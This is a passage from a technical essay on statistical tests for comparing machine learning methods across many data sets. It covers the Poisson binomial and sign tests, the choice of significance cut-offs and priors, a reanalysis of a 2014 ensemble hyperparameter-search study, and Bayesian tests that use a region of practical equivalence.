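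0.024 × 0.0625 + 0.268 × 0.3125 + 0.492 × 0.6875 + 0.216 × 0.9375 = 0.626.

The lower figure is lower because three data sets are a small sample, however well we know the results on them. In the baycomp guide's example, A wins on 30 of 50 data sets. If the test sets were so large that every result was certain, A would be better on a majority of the 50 with probability 1, but the probability that A wins more often in the context would be 0.92.

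There is a further choice to make. The calculation above takes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 as fixed, but if A is generally the better method, that is a reason to believe that it was really better on the doubtful data sets too. A full application of Bayes' rule lets the data sets inform each other in this way. With the same flat prior, the posterior density of q is proportional to the product, over all data sets, of

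q × p_j + (1 − q) × (1 − p_j).

For 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, this gives a probability of 0.70 that q is above one half. That it nearly equals the majority figure is a coincidence, as other examples show:

| Results | Majority of these data sets | Lead in the context, p's held fixed | Lead in the context, full Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 30 certain wins, 20 certain losses | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
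| Ten data sets with p = 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 10 certain wins, 2 certain losses, 988 ties | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.99 |

In the third row, no single result is convincing, but ten results in the same direction are convincing together. Counting only significant wins gets this case wrong.

The fourth row has 988 ties and 12 informative results. If a tie has p = 0.5, its factor in the full Bayes product is one half whatever q is, so it has no effect on the posterior. The other two calculations treat each tie as a fair coin flip, and the ties outweigh the informative results. The full calculation therefore agrees with discarding ties in the sign test, which was the better choice there as well.

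Whether the majority or the context matters depends on where the method will be used. A weather service choosing a forecasting method for its own 15 stations, with data from all 15, should look at the majority, while someone recommending a method to strangers should look at the context. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) similarly argues that a natural measure of performance is the probability of winning a future data set.

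### Which of the two the original test computes

Lacoste and colleagues define "better" relative to a context, and Williams describes their test as a way of estimating the winning frequency in that context. In 2014 Lacoste and colleagues called it a Bayesian analogue of the sign test, which also makes an inference about a population.

Their wording leaves some doubt, however, because they also use "context" for the collection of data sets itself. In the other 2014 paper, on ensembles built by sequential search, Lacoste and colleagues say the test derives a posterior distribution for the winning frequency and sums the probability above 0.5. But they define that frequency as the share of wins on the data sets at hand, so the description could also fit the majority calculation.

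The printed probabilities help to show which calculation the paper used. On 38 classification data sets, it gives a probability of 0.509 that one ensemble method is better than another, and 0.491 for the reverse. These add up to 1, as do all the other pairs in the same table. With an even number of data sets, the majority calculation also allows a 19–19 split, which would have a probability of about 13 percent or more for two methods this close, so the two printed probabilities would add up to less than 1. The paper may have divided even splits between the methods or filled in half of the table from the other half, but most likely it computed a posterior for the whole context.

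Anyone who uses a program for this test should check which probability it computes. A quick way is to enter 30 certain wins and 20 certain losses. A result of 1 means that the program computes the probability of winning on a majority of the data sets.

### How it compares with the sign test

Lacoste and colleagues noticed that the probabilities from their test were strongly correlated with p-values from the sign test. This is expected because, if every win is certain and the prior is flat, the probability that A is better in the context is exactly 1 minus the average of two one-sided sign test p-values, one for the observed number of wins and one for one more win. For example, the one-sided p-value is 0.0193 for 10 wins out of 12 and 0.0032 for 11, so with 10 wins the probability that A is better is 0.989.

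The two tests can disagree when some wins are uncertain. Suppose A wins 9 of 12 data sets and B wins the other three. The probability that the winner's predictor is really better is only 0.55 on each data set A wins, but 0.99 on each one B wins. The sign test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.07 in A's favour. The recursion gives a probability of 0.16 that A is better on a majority of the data sets and 0.63 that B is, with an even split accounting for the rest. The full Bayes calculation gives a probability of 0.13 that A wins more often in the context.

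In *Agnostic Bayesian Learning of Ensembles* (2014), Lacoste and colleagues report both measures and warn that a low p-value does not guarantee a high probability, or the reverse. Their main finding holds on both. The probability that their best-ranked ensemble was better than keeping the best single predictor was 0.91 on the 38 classification data sets and 0.99 on 22 regression data sets with squared error as the loss. For a second combination method, a linear model trained on the predictors' outputs, the probability of beating the single predictor on the classification data was only 0.79.

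In their paper on sequential search, Lacoste and colleagues plotted the test's probability as the methods worked through their 150 hyperparameter configurations. They counted a probability above 0.8 as significant and above 0.9 as highly significant. The ensemble version of the search usually led the single-predictor version from the first few steps, but for neural networks the single-predictor version was significantly better for a few steps at the beginning.

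Lacoste and colleagues reported in 2012 that the Poisson binomial test was more reliable in their experiments than both the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. There is more detailed evidence for a later version of the test, which also covers cross-validation.

### A version for cross-validation

The original test assumes a single test set for each data set. Many comparisons use ten-fold cross-validation instead, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. This gives ten differences in accuracy between the two methods, or 100 if the researcher repeats the procedure ten times with new splits.

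These differences are not independent, because any two training sets from the same ten-fold split share eight ninths of their examples. An ordinary t-test ignores the overlap and finds far too many differences that don't exist. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003, known as the correlated t-test. For n differences with mean m and standard deviation s, it uses

t = m / ( s × √(1/n + test size / training size) ).

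The ordinary t-test has only 1/n under the square root. With ten folds, the second term stays at 1/9 no matter how many times the cross-validation is repeated.

Suppose A is one percentage point more accurate than B on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of two points. After one run of ten-fold cross-validation, t is 1.09 and the probability that A is better is 0.85. Ten runs with the same mean and standard deviation raise the probability to 0.92, and further runs could not raise it above 0.93. The ordinary t-test on the 100 differences from ten runs gives t = 5, which would make A's lead look almost certain.

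The correction is a rule of thumb. It is equivalent to assuming that the correlation between the differences is 0.1, the share of the data in each test part. Nadeau and Bengio proved that no unbiased estimate of the correlation exists. Corani and Benavoli show that the usual alternative, the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value that makes the observed results most probable), is always 0, so they keep the fixed value. Repeated runs also reuse the same test examples, which creates a second kind of correlation that the formula ignores. Corani and Benavoli knew of no method that handles it.

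One version of the Poisson binomial test uses the correlated t-test to compute, for each data set, the posterior probability that a method is better. The prior is chosen so that this probability equals one minus the one-sided p-value. The test then treats each data set as a biased coin, tosses the whole set of coins 100,000 times, and records how often each number of wins comes up. It declares a method significantly better if the method wins on a majority of the data sets in more than 95 percent of the trials.

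An artificial example shows how this test differs from the signed-rank test. Method A is ahead of method B by 0.1 on five data sets and behind by 0.1 on five others. In one case all the differences are equally noisy, and in the other the noise is three times as large on the data sets where A is behind. Over 5,000 repetitions, the signed-rank test's p-values had almost the same distribution in both cases, while the new test's probabilities changed a lot because B's wins were less certain in the second case.

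### Simulations with known differences

To measure how often each test is right, Corani and Benavoli simulated data sets in which they controlled the difference between two methods. Each example had one yes-or-no feature that matched the correct answer with a set probability, such as 0.55. One method learned to use the feature and so had an accuracy of about 0.55. The other ignored it and predicted the more frequent answer, with an accuracy of 0.5.

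They generated 50 data sets of between 25 and 1,000 examples each, ran cross-validation on them, applied both tests at a one-sided threshold of 0.05, and repeated all this 5,000 times for each size of difference from 0 to 0.1. The results depended on the number of cross-validation runs:

| | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson binomial test | Generally less powerful than the signed-rank test | Generally more powerful |
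| Signed-rank test | – | About the same power as with one run |
| False positives, both tests | Below 5% | Below 5% |

The signed-rank test hardly benefits from extra runs because it uses only the average difference on each data set. The Poisson binomial test also uses the uncertainty in that difference, which shrinks with more runs. In a second simulation, the true difference varied from one data set to the next, with some extreme values. The pattern was the same, though the signed-rank test's advantage with one run was slight. Both simulations led to the same conclusions when repeated with 25 data sets.

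The Poisson binomial test is cautious because it in effect counts the noise in the test results twice, once in the p's and again in a coin toss for each data set. If the methods are equally accurate on every data set, each p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so with L data sets the sum of the p's has a standard deviation of √(L/12). The coin tosses have a standard deviation of about √(L/6). To reach a probability of 0.95, the sum has to exceed L/2 by 1.645 × √(L/6), which is 2.33 of its own standard deviations. This happens by chance about 1 percent of the time, instead of the nominal 5 percent.

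These simulations leave out an important case, where neither method is better overall but each is truly better on some data sets. The first simulation used the same difference on every data set. In the second, Corani and Benavoli set the spread of the differences equal to their median, so a median of zero apparently also meant no difference on any data set. The low rate of false positives therefore applies to two methods that are equally accurate on every data set.

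### Five classifiers on 54 real data sets

Corani and Benavoli also compared five classification methods on 54 data sets from the UCI repository, with ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation on each. Three of the methods were naive Bayes, which is a simple probabilistic method, and two refinements of it called AODE and HNB. The other two were J48, which is an implementation of C4.5, and a variant called J48-gr. They tested each of the ten possible pairs on the first 27 data sets in alphabetical order, on the other 27, and on all 54.

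| | Data sets 1–27 | Data sets 28–54 | All 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences found by the Poisson binomial test | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Differences found by the signed-rank test | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The Poisson binomial test found the same seven differences each time. Corani and Benavoli conclude that it is more powerful and more replicable. They note that several of the differences, such as the advantage of AODE and HNB over naive Bayes, agree with the literature.

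The agreement between the two halves is good evidence because they share no data sets. The greater number of findings is weaker evidence because nobody knows the right answers for real data sets. On all 54 data sets, the signed-rank test found HNB better than J48 and J48-gr, but the Poisson binomial test did not. The Poisson binomial test found both versions of J48 better than naive Bayes, which the signed-rank test never did. One possible reason is that HNB leads by large margins on some data sets. This helps it in the signed-rank test, but in the Poisson binomial test a larger margin adds nothing once a win is nearly certain.

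Some of the extra power may also come from testing a weaker claim. Corani and Benavoli say their conclusions apply to the data sets in the sample, not to the population they came from. Suppose two methods are each better on half of all tasks, and we know almost for certain which is better on each of 50 data sets. One method will have a majority in 89 percent of such collections, and each time it will be significantly better according to the test. That is correct for those 50 data sets but would be a false positive as a claim about new ones. Larger test sets or more cross-validation runs would make the problem worse.

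The simplest fix is to keep the probabilities from the correlated t-test but put them into the full Bayes product instead of counting majorities. If the winner is certain on each of 50 data sets, a method then needs 31 wins, rather than a majority of 26, to reach a probability of 0.95 that it wins more often in the context. Corani and Benavoli suggested a hierarchical test, which models the population of data sets directly. *Time for a change* (2016) uses such a test to predict the difference between two methods on the next data set.

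## Which threshold justifies a claim of superiority

The sign test produces a p-value, and the Poisson binomial test produces a probability that A is better than B. To claim that A is better, researchers must choose a cut-off for these numbers. The cut-offs in published comparisons look similar but differ a lot in strictness.

### The cut-offs in use

In *Sequential Model-Based Ensemble Optimization*, Lacoste and colleagues called a result significant if Pr(A ≻ B), the probability from the Poisson binomial test, was above 0.8, and highly significant if it was above 0.9. For the sign test, the two levels were p-values below 0.1 and 0.05. Their tables have a coloured dot for each test beside the winning frequencies, so readers can see where the tests disagree. In *Agnostic Bayesian Learning of Ensembles*, from the same year, Lacoste and colleagues printed the probabilities and highlighted the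 cells where a one-sided sign test gave a p-value below 0.1.

Other researchers require a higher probability. Corani and Benavoli declare a winner only if the probability that it is better is above 0.95. *Time for a change* uses the same default but allows 0.90 or 0.80 where the context justifies it. Williams suggests 0.95 and mentions 0.90 and 0.99 as alternatives. Demšar's examples use a two-sided p-value of 0.05.

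*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) applies its cut-offs to the winning frequency itself. It recommends calling A better if the average estimate of A's chance of winning is above 0.70, and calling the two methods equivalent if it is below 0.55. Suppose A wins 120 of 200 data sets. With a flat prior, the probability that A wins more often in general is 0.998, which passes every other cut-off here. But the average estimate of A's winning frequency is 0.60, which is between the two thresholds, so the rule supports neither conclusion. The rule is lenient on very small collections. Three wins out of three give an average estimate of 0.80, which is enough to call A better.

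The word "significant" therefore covers a wide range of evidence. *Agnostic Bayesian Learning of Ensembles* reports an experiment with cross-validation on 38 classification data sets, in which Lacoste and colleagues called their ensembles significantly better than keeping the single best predictor. The probability that the ensembles were better was 0.84, which would have been too low for Corani and Benavoli to claim superiority.

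### The same wins under each rule

To compare the rules, suppose the winner on every data set is certain and the prior is flat. The posterior probability that A is better then has a simple form. If A wins w of n data sets,

Pr(A ≻ B) = the probability of at most w heads in n + 1 tosses of a fair coin.

To see why, suppose we draw the true winning frequency q uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and then draw another number the same way for each of the n data sets. A wins a data set if that data set's number is below q. If A wins w times, q is the (w + 1)th smallest of the n + 1 numbers. It is therefore above one half exactly when at most w of the n + 1 numbers are below one half, and each number has an even chance of being below one half.

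The next table applies this to 22 data sets, the number in the regression collection of the 2014 ensemble study. It also gives the p-values from the sign test and a second posterior, computed with a sceptical prior equivalent to having already seen ten wins and ten losses.

| Wins out of 22 | Pr(A ≻ B), flat prior | Pr(A ≻ B), sceptical prior | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.798 | 0.729 | 0.262 | 0.523 |
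| 14 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| 15 | 0.953 | 0.889 | 0.067 | 0.134 |
| 16 | 0.983 | 0.937 | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| 17 | 0.995 | 0.967 | 0.008 | 0.017 |

With 15 wins, A's lead is "highly significant" on the probability scale of the 2014 study and also passes the 0.95 threshold of Corani and Benavoli. The same 15 wins are significant in a one-sided sign test but not in a two-sided one.

The flat-prior column is always slightly above one minus the one-sided p-value, and the gap shrinks as the number of data sets grows. That gives a rough conversion:

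| Cut-off on Pr(A ≻ B) | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

A probability of 0.95 that one method is better corresponds to a p-value of 0.10 in the usual two-sided test, not 0.05. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.4, which hardly anyone would report as a finding.

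*Time for a change* quotes a published claim that a method outperforms its rivals "at the 90% confidence level". With a flat prior, the probability that the method is better would be about 0.90 if the test was one-sided and about 0.95 if it was two-sided. The sceptical prior would lower both probabilities.

Wins come in whole numbers, so each rule can also be stated as the number of wins it requires. The last two columns of this table are for 22 data sets and assume a researcher who tests whichever method is ahead. They show how often the researcher would declare a winner between two equally good methods, and how often the researcher would identify a method with a true winning frequency of 0.7.

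| Rule | Wins needed out of 22 | Wins needed out of 39 | Winner declared, equal methods | Better method identified, true frequency 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pr above 0.8 | 14 | 23 | 29% | 81% |
| Pr above 0.9 | 15 | 24 | 13% | 67% |
| Pr above 0.95 | 15 | 25 | 13% | 67% |
| One-sided p below 0.1 | 15 | 24 | 13% | 67% |
| One-sided p below 0.05 | 16 | 26 | 5% | 49% |
| Two-sided p below 0.1 | 16 | 26 | 5% | 49% |
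| Two-sided p below 0.05 | 17 | 27 | 2% | 31% |

On 22 data sets, cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95 both require 15 wins, because 14 wins give 0.895 and 15 give 0.953. The strictest rule requires only three more wins than the most lenient, but it lowers the chance of declaring a winner when there is none from 29 percent to 2 percent, and the chance of finding a real lead from 81 percent to 31 percent.

The comparison is complicated because Corani and Benavoli apply their 0.95 threshold to the probability of winning on a majority of the data sets at hand, whereas the table applies it to the probability of winning more often in general. In practice, some wins are also doubtful, which can move the Poisson binomial probability away from the values in the table.

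### The 2014 ensemble study

In the 2014 study, random search (RS) and sequential search (SMBO) each keep the configuration with the lowest validation error out of 150. SMBO fits a statistical model to the errors so far and next tests the configuration with the highest expected improvement.

The ensemble methods, ERS and ESMBO, combine several configurations because the one with the lowest error on a finite validation set may not be the best. They draw many bootstrap copies of the validation set, find the configuration with the lowest error on each copy, and combine the chosen predictors by voting or averaging their outputs. ERS does this with random configurations. ESMBO runs a separate sequential search for each copy, and the searches take turns training predictors. ESMBO records each predictor's error on every copy for all the searches to use, so the whole ensemble needs no more training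 runs than a single search.

Lacoste and colleagues repeated the comparison in seven search spaces, one for each combination of algorithm and problem type. The three regression spaces were for support vector regression (with three hyperparameters), random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The four classification spaces were for support vector machines, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks with two hidden layers. The neural networks had five hyperparameters: the sizes of the two layers and three penalties on the weights.

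The regression data sets came from a public collection by Louis Torgo. Most of the 39 classification data sets came from a collection built from the UCI and Delve repositories, to which MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, was added. Problems with many classes were turned into two-class problems by merging classes or selecting pairs of them. If any original data set supplied more than one of these problems, the 39 results are not fully independent.

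The published winning frequencies can be turned back into approximate counts by multiplying them by the number of data sets. For example, ESMBO beat SMBO with a frequency of 0.82 in support vector regression, which is 18 of 22. These are the counts for ESMBO:

| Search space | Data sets | Wins over ERS | Wins over SMBO | Wins over RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 22 | 14.5 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
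| Boosted trees, regression | 22 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| Random forest, regression | 22 | 11.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Support vector machine | 39 | 21.8 | 21.5 | 21.1 |
| Boosted trees, classification | 39 | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Random forest, classification | 39 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 23.4 |
| Neural network | 39 | 29.6 | 22.2 | 29.3 |

Many of the counts are not whole numbers because the frequencies are rounded to two decimals, ties count as half a win, and Lacoste and colleagues averaged the values over the last 15 iterations (after 136 to 150 configurations). The count of 16.7 must come partly from averaging, because the frequency in the table is 0.76, while 16.5 wins would give 0.75 and 17 would give 0.77.

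Averaging removes some of the variation between iterations and prevents anyone from choosing a favourable iteration to report. It does not add evidence, because all 15 counts come from the same data sets and mostly the same trained predictors, so the sample is still 22 or 39 data sets. Averaging also changes the test results slightly. If the count alternates between 13 and 15, the average probability is 0.876, whereas a steady 14 gives 0.895.

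#### Ensembles against single configurations

The study's main conclusion is that ESMBO outperforms ordinary sequential search (SMBO). The regression results meet nearly every threshold for this claim. ESMBO beat SMBO on 18 of the 22 data sets in one search space and on 20 in another. In the third it won on 16.7, just short of the 17 required by a two-sided test at the 0.05 level.

In classification, whether ESMBO can be said to beat SMBO depends on the threshold. With boosted trees, 25.4 wins out of 39 give a probability above 0.95 but fall short of the 26 needed for a two-sided p-value below 0.1. With random forests, 26.1 wins meet that threshold but not the 27 needed for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. With neural networks, 22.2 wins give a probability of about 0.80, right at the most lenient cut-off, and with support vector machines, 21.5 wins give only about 0.73. Across all seven search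 spaces, ESMBO beats SMBO in five if the threshold is a probability above 0.9, but in only two, both for regression, if it is a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

These verdicts assume no ties, but the published tables don't show how many there were. Lacoste and colleagues discarded ties in the sign test. The 26 wins for random forests could, for instance, be 24 wins, 11 losses and four ties, which would give a two-sided p-value of 0.041 instead of 0.053. A few ties can reverse a verdict this close to the cut-off.

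#### Sequential search against random search

Lacoste and colleagues also concluded that combining the ensemble with sequential search clearly helps in difficult search spaces, naming support vector regression and neural networks. The evidence is how often ESMBO beats ERS, which builds its ensemble from random configurations. ESMBO has 29.6 wins out of 39 for neural networks, which passes every rule, but its 14.5 out of 22 for support vector regression is much less clear.

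Treating the half win as a tie gives ESMBO 14 wins and 7 losses, with a one-sided p-value of 0.095, a two-sided p-value of 0.19 and a flat-prior probability of 0.93. Averaging the results for 14 and 15 wins instead gives a one-sided p-value of 0.105 and a probability of 0.92. The lead is "highly significant" on the probability scale, but I would not call it clear. The one-sided p-value is above or below 0.1 depending on how I count the half win, and the lead fails the 0.95 probability threshold and both two-sided tests.

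 Fourteen wins and seven losses are a reasonable hint that sequential search helps there.

Without an ensemble, sequential search (SMBO) has an even weaker record against random search (RS). SMBO beat RS on 14.1, 12.8 and 14.5 of the 22 regression data sets in the three search spaces. In two of the three, this gives a probability above 0.8 that SMBO is better, but the counts support little beyond that. In classification, SMBO was ahead only with neural networks, where it won on 26.5 of 39 data sets. With the other three algorithms, RS was level or slightly ahead.

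The paper also claims that no method significantly outperforms ESMBO, and this holds under every rule. ESMBO's worst results, 10.6 wins out of 22 and 18.7 out of 39, were both against ERS and close to an even split. However, the study makes 42 comparisons, six pairs in each of seven search spaces, and a cut-off of 0.8 would produce several winners by chance. Corrections for this belong with the comparison of more than two methods.

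### What should set the threshold

#### The cost of each error

A researcher who declares the wrong winner misleads people, and one who declares no winner may withhold something useful. If a wrong claim costs C and making no claim costs c, the expected cost of claiming that A is better is C × (1 − Pr(A ≻ B)). Making the claim is worthwhile when this is below c, that is, when

Pr(A ≻ B) > 1 − c/C.

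*Time for a change* uses a loss of 20 for a wrong decision and 1 for no decision, which gives a threshold of 0.95. If the loss for no decision stays at 1, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.8 when the loss for a wrong decision is 5, 0.9 when it is 10, and 0.99 when it is 100.

The harm from a wrong claim depends on how the result is used. Someone screening 30 ideas to decide which deserve a larger experiment loses little by following up a false lead, so 0.8 is reasonable. A team choosing between two free programs for a new project has to pick one, and if the programs are equally easy to use, anything above 0.5 is a reason to take A. A paper that recommends replacing a standard method may cause hundreds of people to rewrite working software, so it needs a much higher threshold.

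A p-value cannot be used in this formula, because it is not the probability that the claim is wrong. *Time for a change* goes a little too far in concluding that there is no principled way to choose a significance level, since a researcher can compare error rates, as in the table of rules above, and choose the balance between false positives and missed leads that suits the purpose. But the habit of using 0.05 for everything has no such justification.

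#### The prior

The formula's result is only as reliable as the probability that goes into it, which depends on the prior. A flat prior implies a 60 percent chance that one of the two methods wins more than 70 percent of tasks. The sceptical prior in the table for 22 data sets puts this chance at only about 5 percent, and it lowers the probability for 15 wins from 0.953 to 0.889.

The 2014 results suggest that either prior can be realistic. Among the 18 regression pairs, 11 had a winning frequency above 0.7 for one of the methods, about what a flat prior would predict. Only two of the 24 classification pairs did, both involving neural networks, which is closer to the sceptical prior. The pairs are related, since each method appears in several of them. The prior for a test should not come from the results being tested, but results like these from earlier studies are a good basis for one.

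The prior matters most when researchers test many methods and few are real improvements. Suppose they test 100 new methods against an established one, each on 22 data sets. Eighty of the new methods are exactly as good as the established one and 20 have a true winning frequency of 0.7. On average, the results would be:

| Wins required | Corresponding rule | False claims | True claims | Share of claims that are false |
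|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Pr above 0.8 | 11.5 | 16.3 | 41% |
| 15 | Pr above 0.95 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 29% |
| 17 | Two-sided p below 0.05 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 10% |

Although the researchers require a probability of 0.95, 29 percent of the methods they announce are no better than the old one. The calculation uses a flat prior, which describes this population of methods very poorly. The strict rule keeps out most false claims but also misses nearly 14 of the 20 real improvements.

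#### A choice made before seeing the results

Only one of the seven rules in the table supports a claim of superiority from 14 wins out of 22. A researcher who chooses the rule after seeing this result can pick that one, and the choice will look respectable because earlier papers have used the same rule. The same applies to choosing between a one-sided and a two-sided test, or between a flat and a sceptical prior. The rule protects readers only if the researcher chooses it before seeing the result.

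A similar issue arises when the results determine how many data sets are used. Suppose a researcher starts with a flat prior, updates the probability that each method is better after every data set, and stops as soon as it exceeds 0.95 for either one. A method that wins on the first four data sets already reaches 0.969. If the two methods are equally good, this researcher will declare a winner by the 22nd data set in 35 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for someone who checks only once, after all 22.

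By a well-known argument, Bayesian probabilities are safe from this problem, under a condition that Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026) state in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*. If the model is exactly right, including the prior, a posterior probability keeps its meaning under any stopping rule, but only on average over the truths that the prior describes, "not for each truth on its own". For example, if true winning frequencies really were spread evenly between 0 and 1, at most 5 percent of the declared winners would be the worse method, however often the researcher looked. This guarantee does not cover the case where the methods are equal, because a flat prior gives that single truth no weight.

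Wurth and colleagues built a procedure that uses this to compare optimisation algorithms, which search for the best solution to a problem. It estimates the probability that one algorithm beats another on a random problem, counting a tie as half a win, and keeps running only the algorithms whose comparisons are still undecided. They checked the procedure on seven benchmarks for which they could compute the true winning probabilities. Models with a separate winning probability for each pair made no more false statements than their posterior probabilities implied, unless the prior led to certainty too early. Models that gave each algorithm a single rating made more false statements than their posterior probabilities implied.

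The number of problems needed also varied severalfold between repetitions on the same benchmark, depending on which problems were drawn. A fixed sample of 1,000 problems would have needed more runs than the early-stopping procedure used on average, and would still have left some pairs undecided in nearly half of the repetitions. For learning methods, where a researcher may have only 22 data sets, stopping early saves less, and a sceptical prior is a sensible precaution. With that prior, four wins in a row give a probability of only 0.79 that the winner is better.

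In the 2014 study, SMBO briefly had a significant lead over ESMBO with neural networks. Each curve has 150 points, however, so some brief crossings of 0.8 are likely even between equal methods. ESMBO's lead at the end is better evidence because it was averaged over a period that did not depend on the shape of the curve.

### Lenient cut-offs, strict cut-offs or none

The case for a lenient cut-off is that collections of data sets are small. On 22 data sets, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level fails to detect a true winning frequency of 0.7 more than two times out of three. Readers often take "not significant" to mean "no difference", so a strict rule also leads to errors, though less visible ones. A researcher can also honestly use a probability cut-off of 0.8 if they present it as a bet at odds of four to one. But calling such a result "significant" would mislead most readers, who will take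 the word to mean a p-value closer to 0.05 than to 0.4.

Those who prefer a strict cut-off can point out that most new methods are small changes to old ones, that researchers choose among many variants and settings before publishing, and that nobody is likely to repeat the comparison on fresh data sets. Each of these raises the true share of false claims above the nominal one. However, even a tiny lead will pass any cut-off if there are enough data sets. For example, winning on 1,060 of 2,000 data sets, or 53 percent, gives a two-sided p-value below 0.01.

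A third option is to report the probability without claiming superiority. Williams cites a principle of the American Statistical Association that scientific conclusions and business or policy decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues argue in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) that a posterior probability is meaningful even below 0.95, because the test returns a probability rather than a yes-or-no decision.

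Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared ROCKET with InceptionTime on 108 data sets, using a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test. The test gave a probability of 77.7 percent that ROCKET is better, 17.3 percent that there is no meaningful difference, and 5 percent that InceptionTime is better. The result fails even the cut-off of 0.8, so a table of verdicts would not show ROCKET's advantage. But someone choosing between the two would want to know that ROCKET is about 15 times as likely to be the better one.

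A fixed threshold can also turn a negligible change in probability into a different conclusion. *Time for a change* reports a probability of 0.897, based on 54 data sets, that AODE is more accurate than naive Bayes by over one percentage point. The prior in that test carries about as much weight as one extra data set. Moving this imaginary data set to one extreme or the other changed the probability to 0.888 or 0.904, which lie on either side of 0.9, although the results were the same. The probability that HNB beats the J48-gr decision tree by the same margin varied between 0.944 and 0.961, on either side of 0.95.

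Reporting probabilities without a verdict also involves arbitrary choices. In the same tutorial, the probability that AODE beats J48 by more than a point is 0.91 with the Bayesian signed-rank test and 0.46 with the hierarchical test, which also accounts for the uncertainty within each data set. This difference is far larger than that between any two cut-offs in common use. A reader who sees only "0.91" cannot know this, so the model and prior need to be reported with the probability.

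Without a cut-off, a writer could call a method "better" in an abstract when the probability is only 0.6. A sensible compromise is to fix a cut-off for that word in advance, based on the consequences of a wrong decision, and to report the probability and the counts of wins, losses and ties for every comparison, including those that miss the cut-off. Readers who weigh the consequences differently or have a different prior can then apply their own cut-off, as they still can with the counts from the 2014 study.

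## Whether the lead is large enough to matter

With enough data sets, a significance test will detect any lead. Suppose A wins on 51 percent of n data sets. The two-sided sign test, using the normal approximation with the half-win correction, reaches p = 0.05 when A's wins exceed n/2 by 0.98√n + 0.5. A's wins exceed n/2 by 0.01n, so the test reaches p = 0.05 at about 9,700 data sets. No collection discussed here is that large, but on the 3,030 data sets of OmniTabBench, winning on 51.8 percent would be significant at that level.

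A lead can also be small because each win is small, and then very few data sets can be enough to make it statistically significant. If one method is a hundredth of a percentage point more accurate than another on all six data sets, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.031.

*Time for a change* (Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and Zaffalon) compares five classifiers on 54 data sets. Two of them, the decision trees J48 and J48-gr, nearly always have about the same accuracy, but the small differences mostly favour J48-gr, so the signed-rank test gives a p-value below 0.001. The paper argues that such tests address the wrong question, because no two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy. The null hypothesis is therefore false before the experiment starts, and the p-value mostly reflects whether the researcher collected enough data to reject it.

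### The region of practical equivalence

They replace the single value zero with a range of differences too small to matter, called the *region of practical equivalence*, or rope. For classifiers they use one percentage point of accuracy in either direction. The posterior distribution of the difference then gives the probability that A is better by more than a point, the probability that the two are practically equivalent, and the probability that B is better by more than a point. If one of these probabilities exceeds a chosen cut-off, such as 0.95, they accept the corresponding conclusion. Otherwise they draw no conclusion.

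The one-point margin is a matter of judgement. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* defends it with the statistician David Hand's argument that small advantages measured in experiments may disappear in practice, because the population changes or the training sample had an unnoticed bias.

Benavoli and colleagues first applied the region to single data sets, comparing all ten pairs of classifiers on each of 54 data sets. The table shows their results at a cut-off of 0.95 beside those of the correlated t-test at the 0.05 level.

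| Correlated t-test | Comparisons | Different by more than a point | Practically equivalent | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

More than a quarter of the significant differences might be too small to matter. Most of the non-significant results are inconclusive, and 40 of the 74 that show equivalence come from comparing J48 with J48-gr, which anyone would expect to perform similarly.

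### The Bayesian sign test

To compare two methods across data sets, the Bayesian sign test counts the data sets on which A leads by more than the margin (n_A), those on which the difference is within the margin (n_E), and those on which B leads by more than the margin (n_B). The unknowns are the chances of these three outcomes on a new data set, θ_A, θ_E and θ_B. Their posterior is a Dirichlet distribution:

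(θ_A, θ_E, θ_B) ~ Dirichlet(n_A, n_E + s, n_B).

The prior is an imaginary data set with weight s. Benavoli and colleagues set s to 0.5 and place the imaginary data set inside the region of practical equivalence, so the prior slightly favours equivalence.

The published average differences between AODE and naive Bayes on 54 data sets put AODE ahead on 44 and naive Bayes ahead on 8, with two ties. The ordinary sign test gives a p-value below one in a million. If differences within one point count as equivalent, AODE is ahead on 24 data sets, the two are equivalent on 27, and naive Bayes is ahead on 3. The posterior is then Dirichlet(24, 27.5, 3). Its mean probabilities for the next data set are 44 percent that AODE leads by more than a point, 50 percent that the two are equivalent, and 6 percent that naive Bayes leads by more than a point.

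The verdict comes from drawing many triples (θ_A, θ_E, θ_B) from this posterior and counting how often each value is the largest. Here equivalence is the largest in about 69 percent of draws and AODE in 31 percent. The 0.69 is the probability that equivalence is the *most likely* of the three outcomes. The probability that the methods will be equivalent on the next data set is lower, about 0.50.

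The difference matters most in large collections. With 1,000 data sets in the same proportions, the probability of equivalence would rise to about 0.97, enough to conclude with confidence that the methods are equivalent, even though AODE would still be ahead by more than a point on 44 percent of the data sets. The three shares are therefore worth reporting along with the conclusion.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

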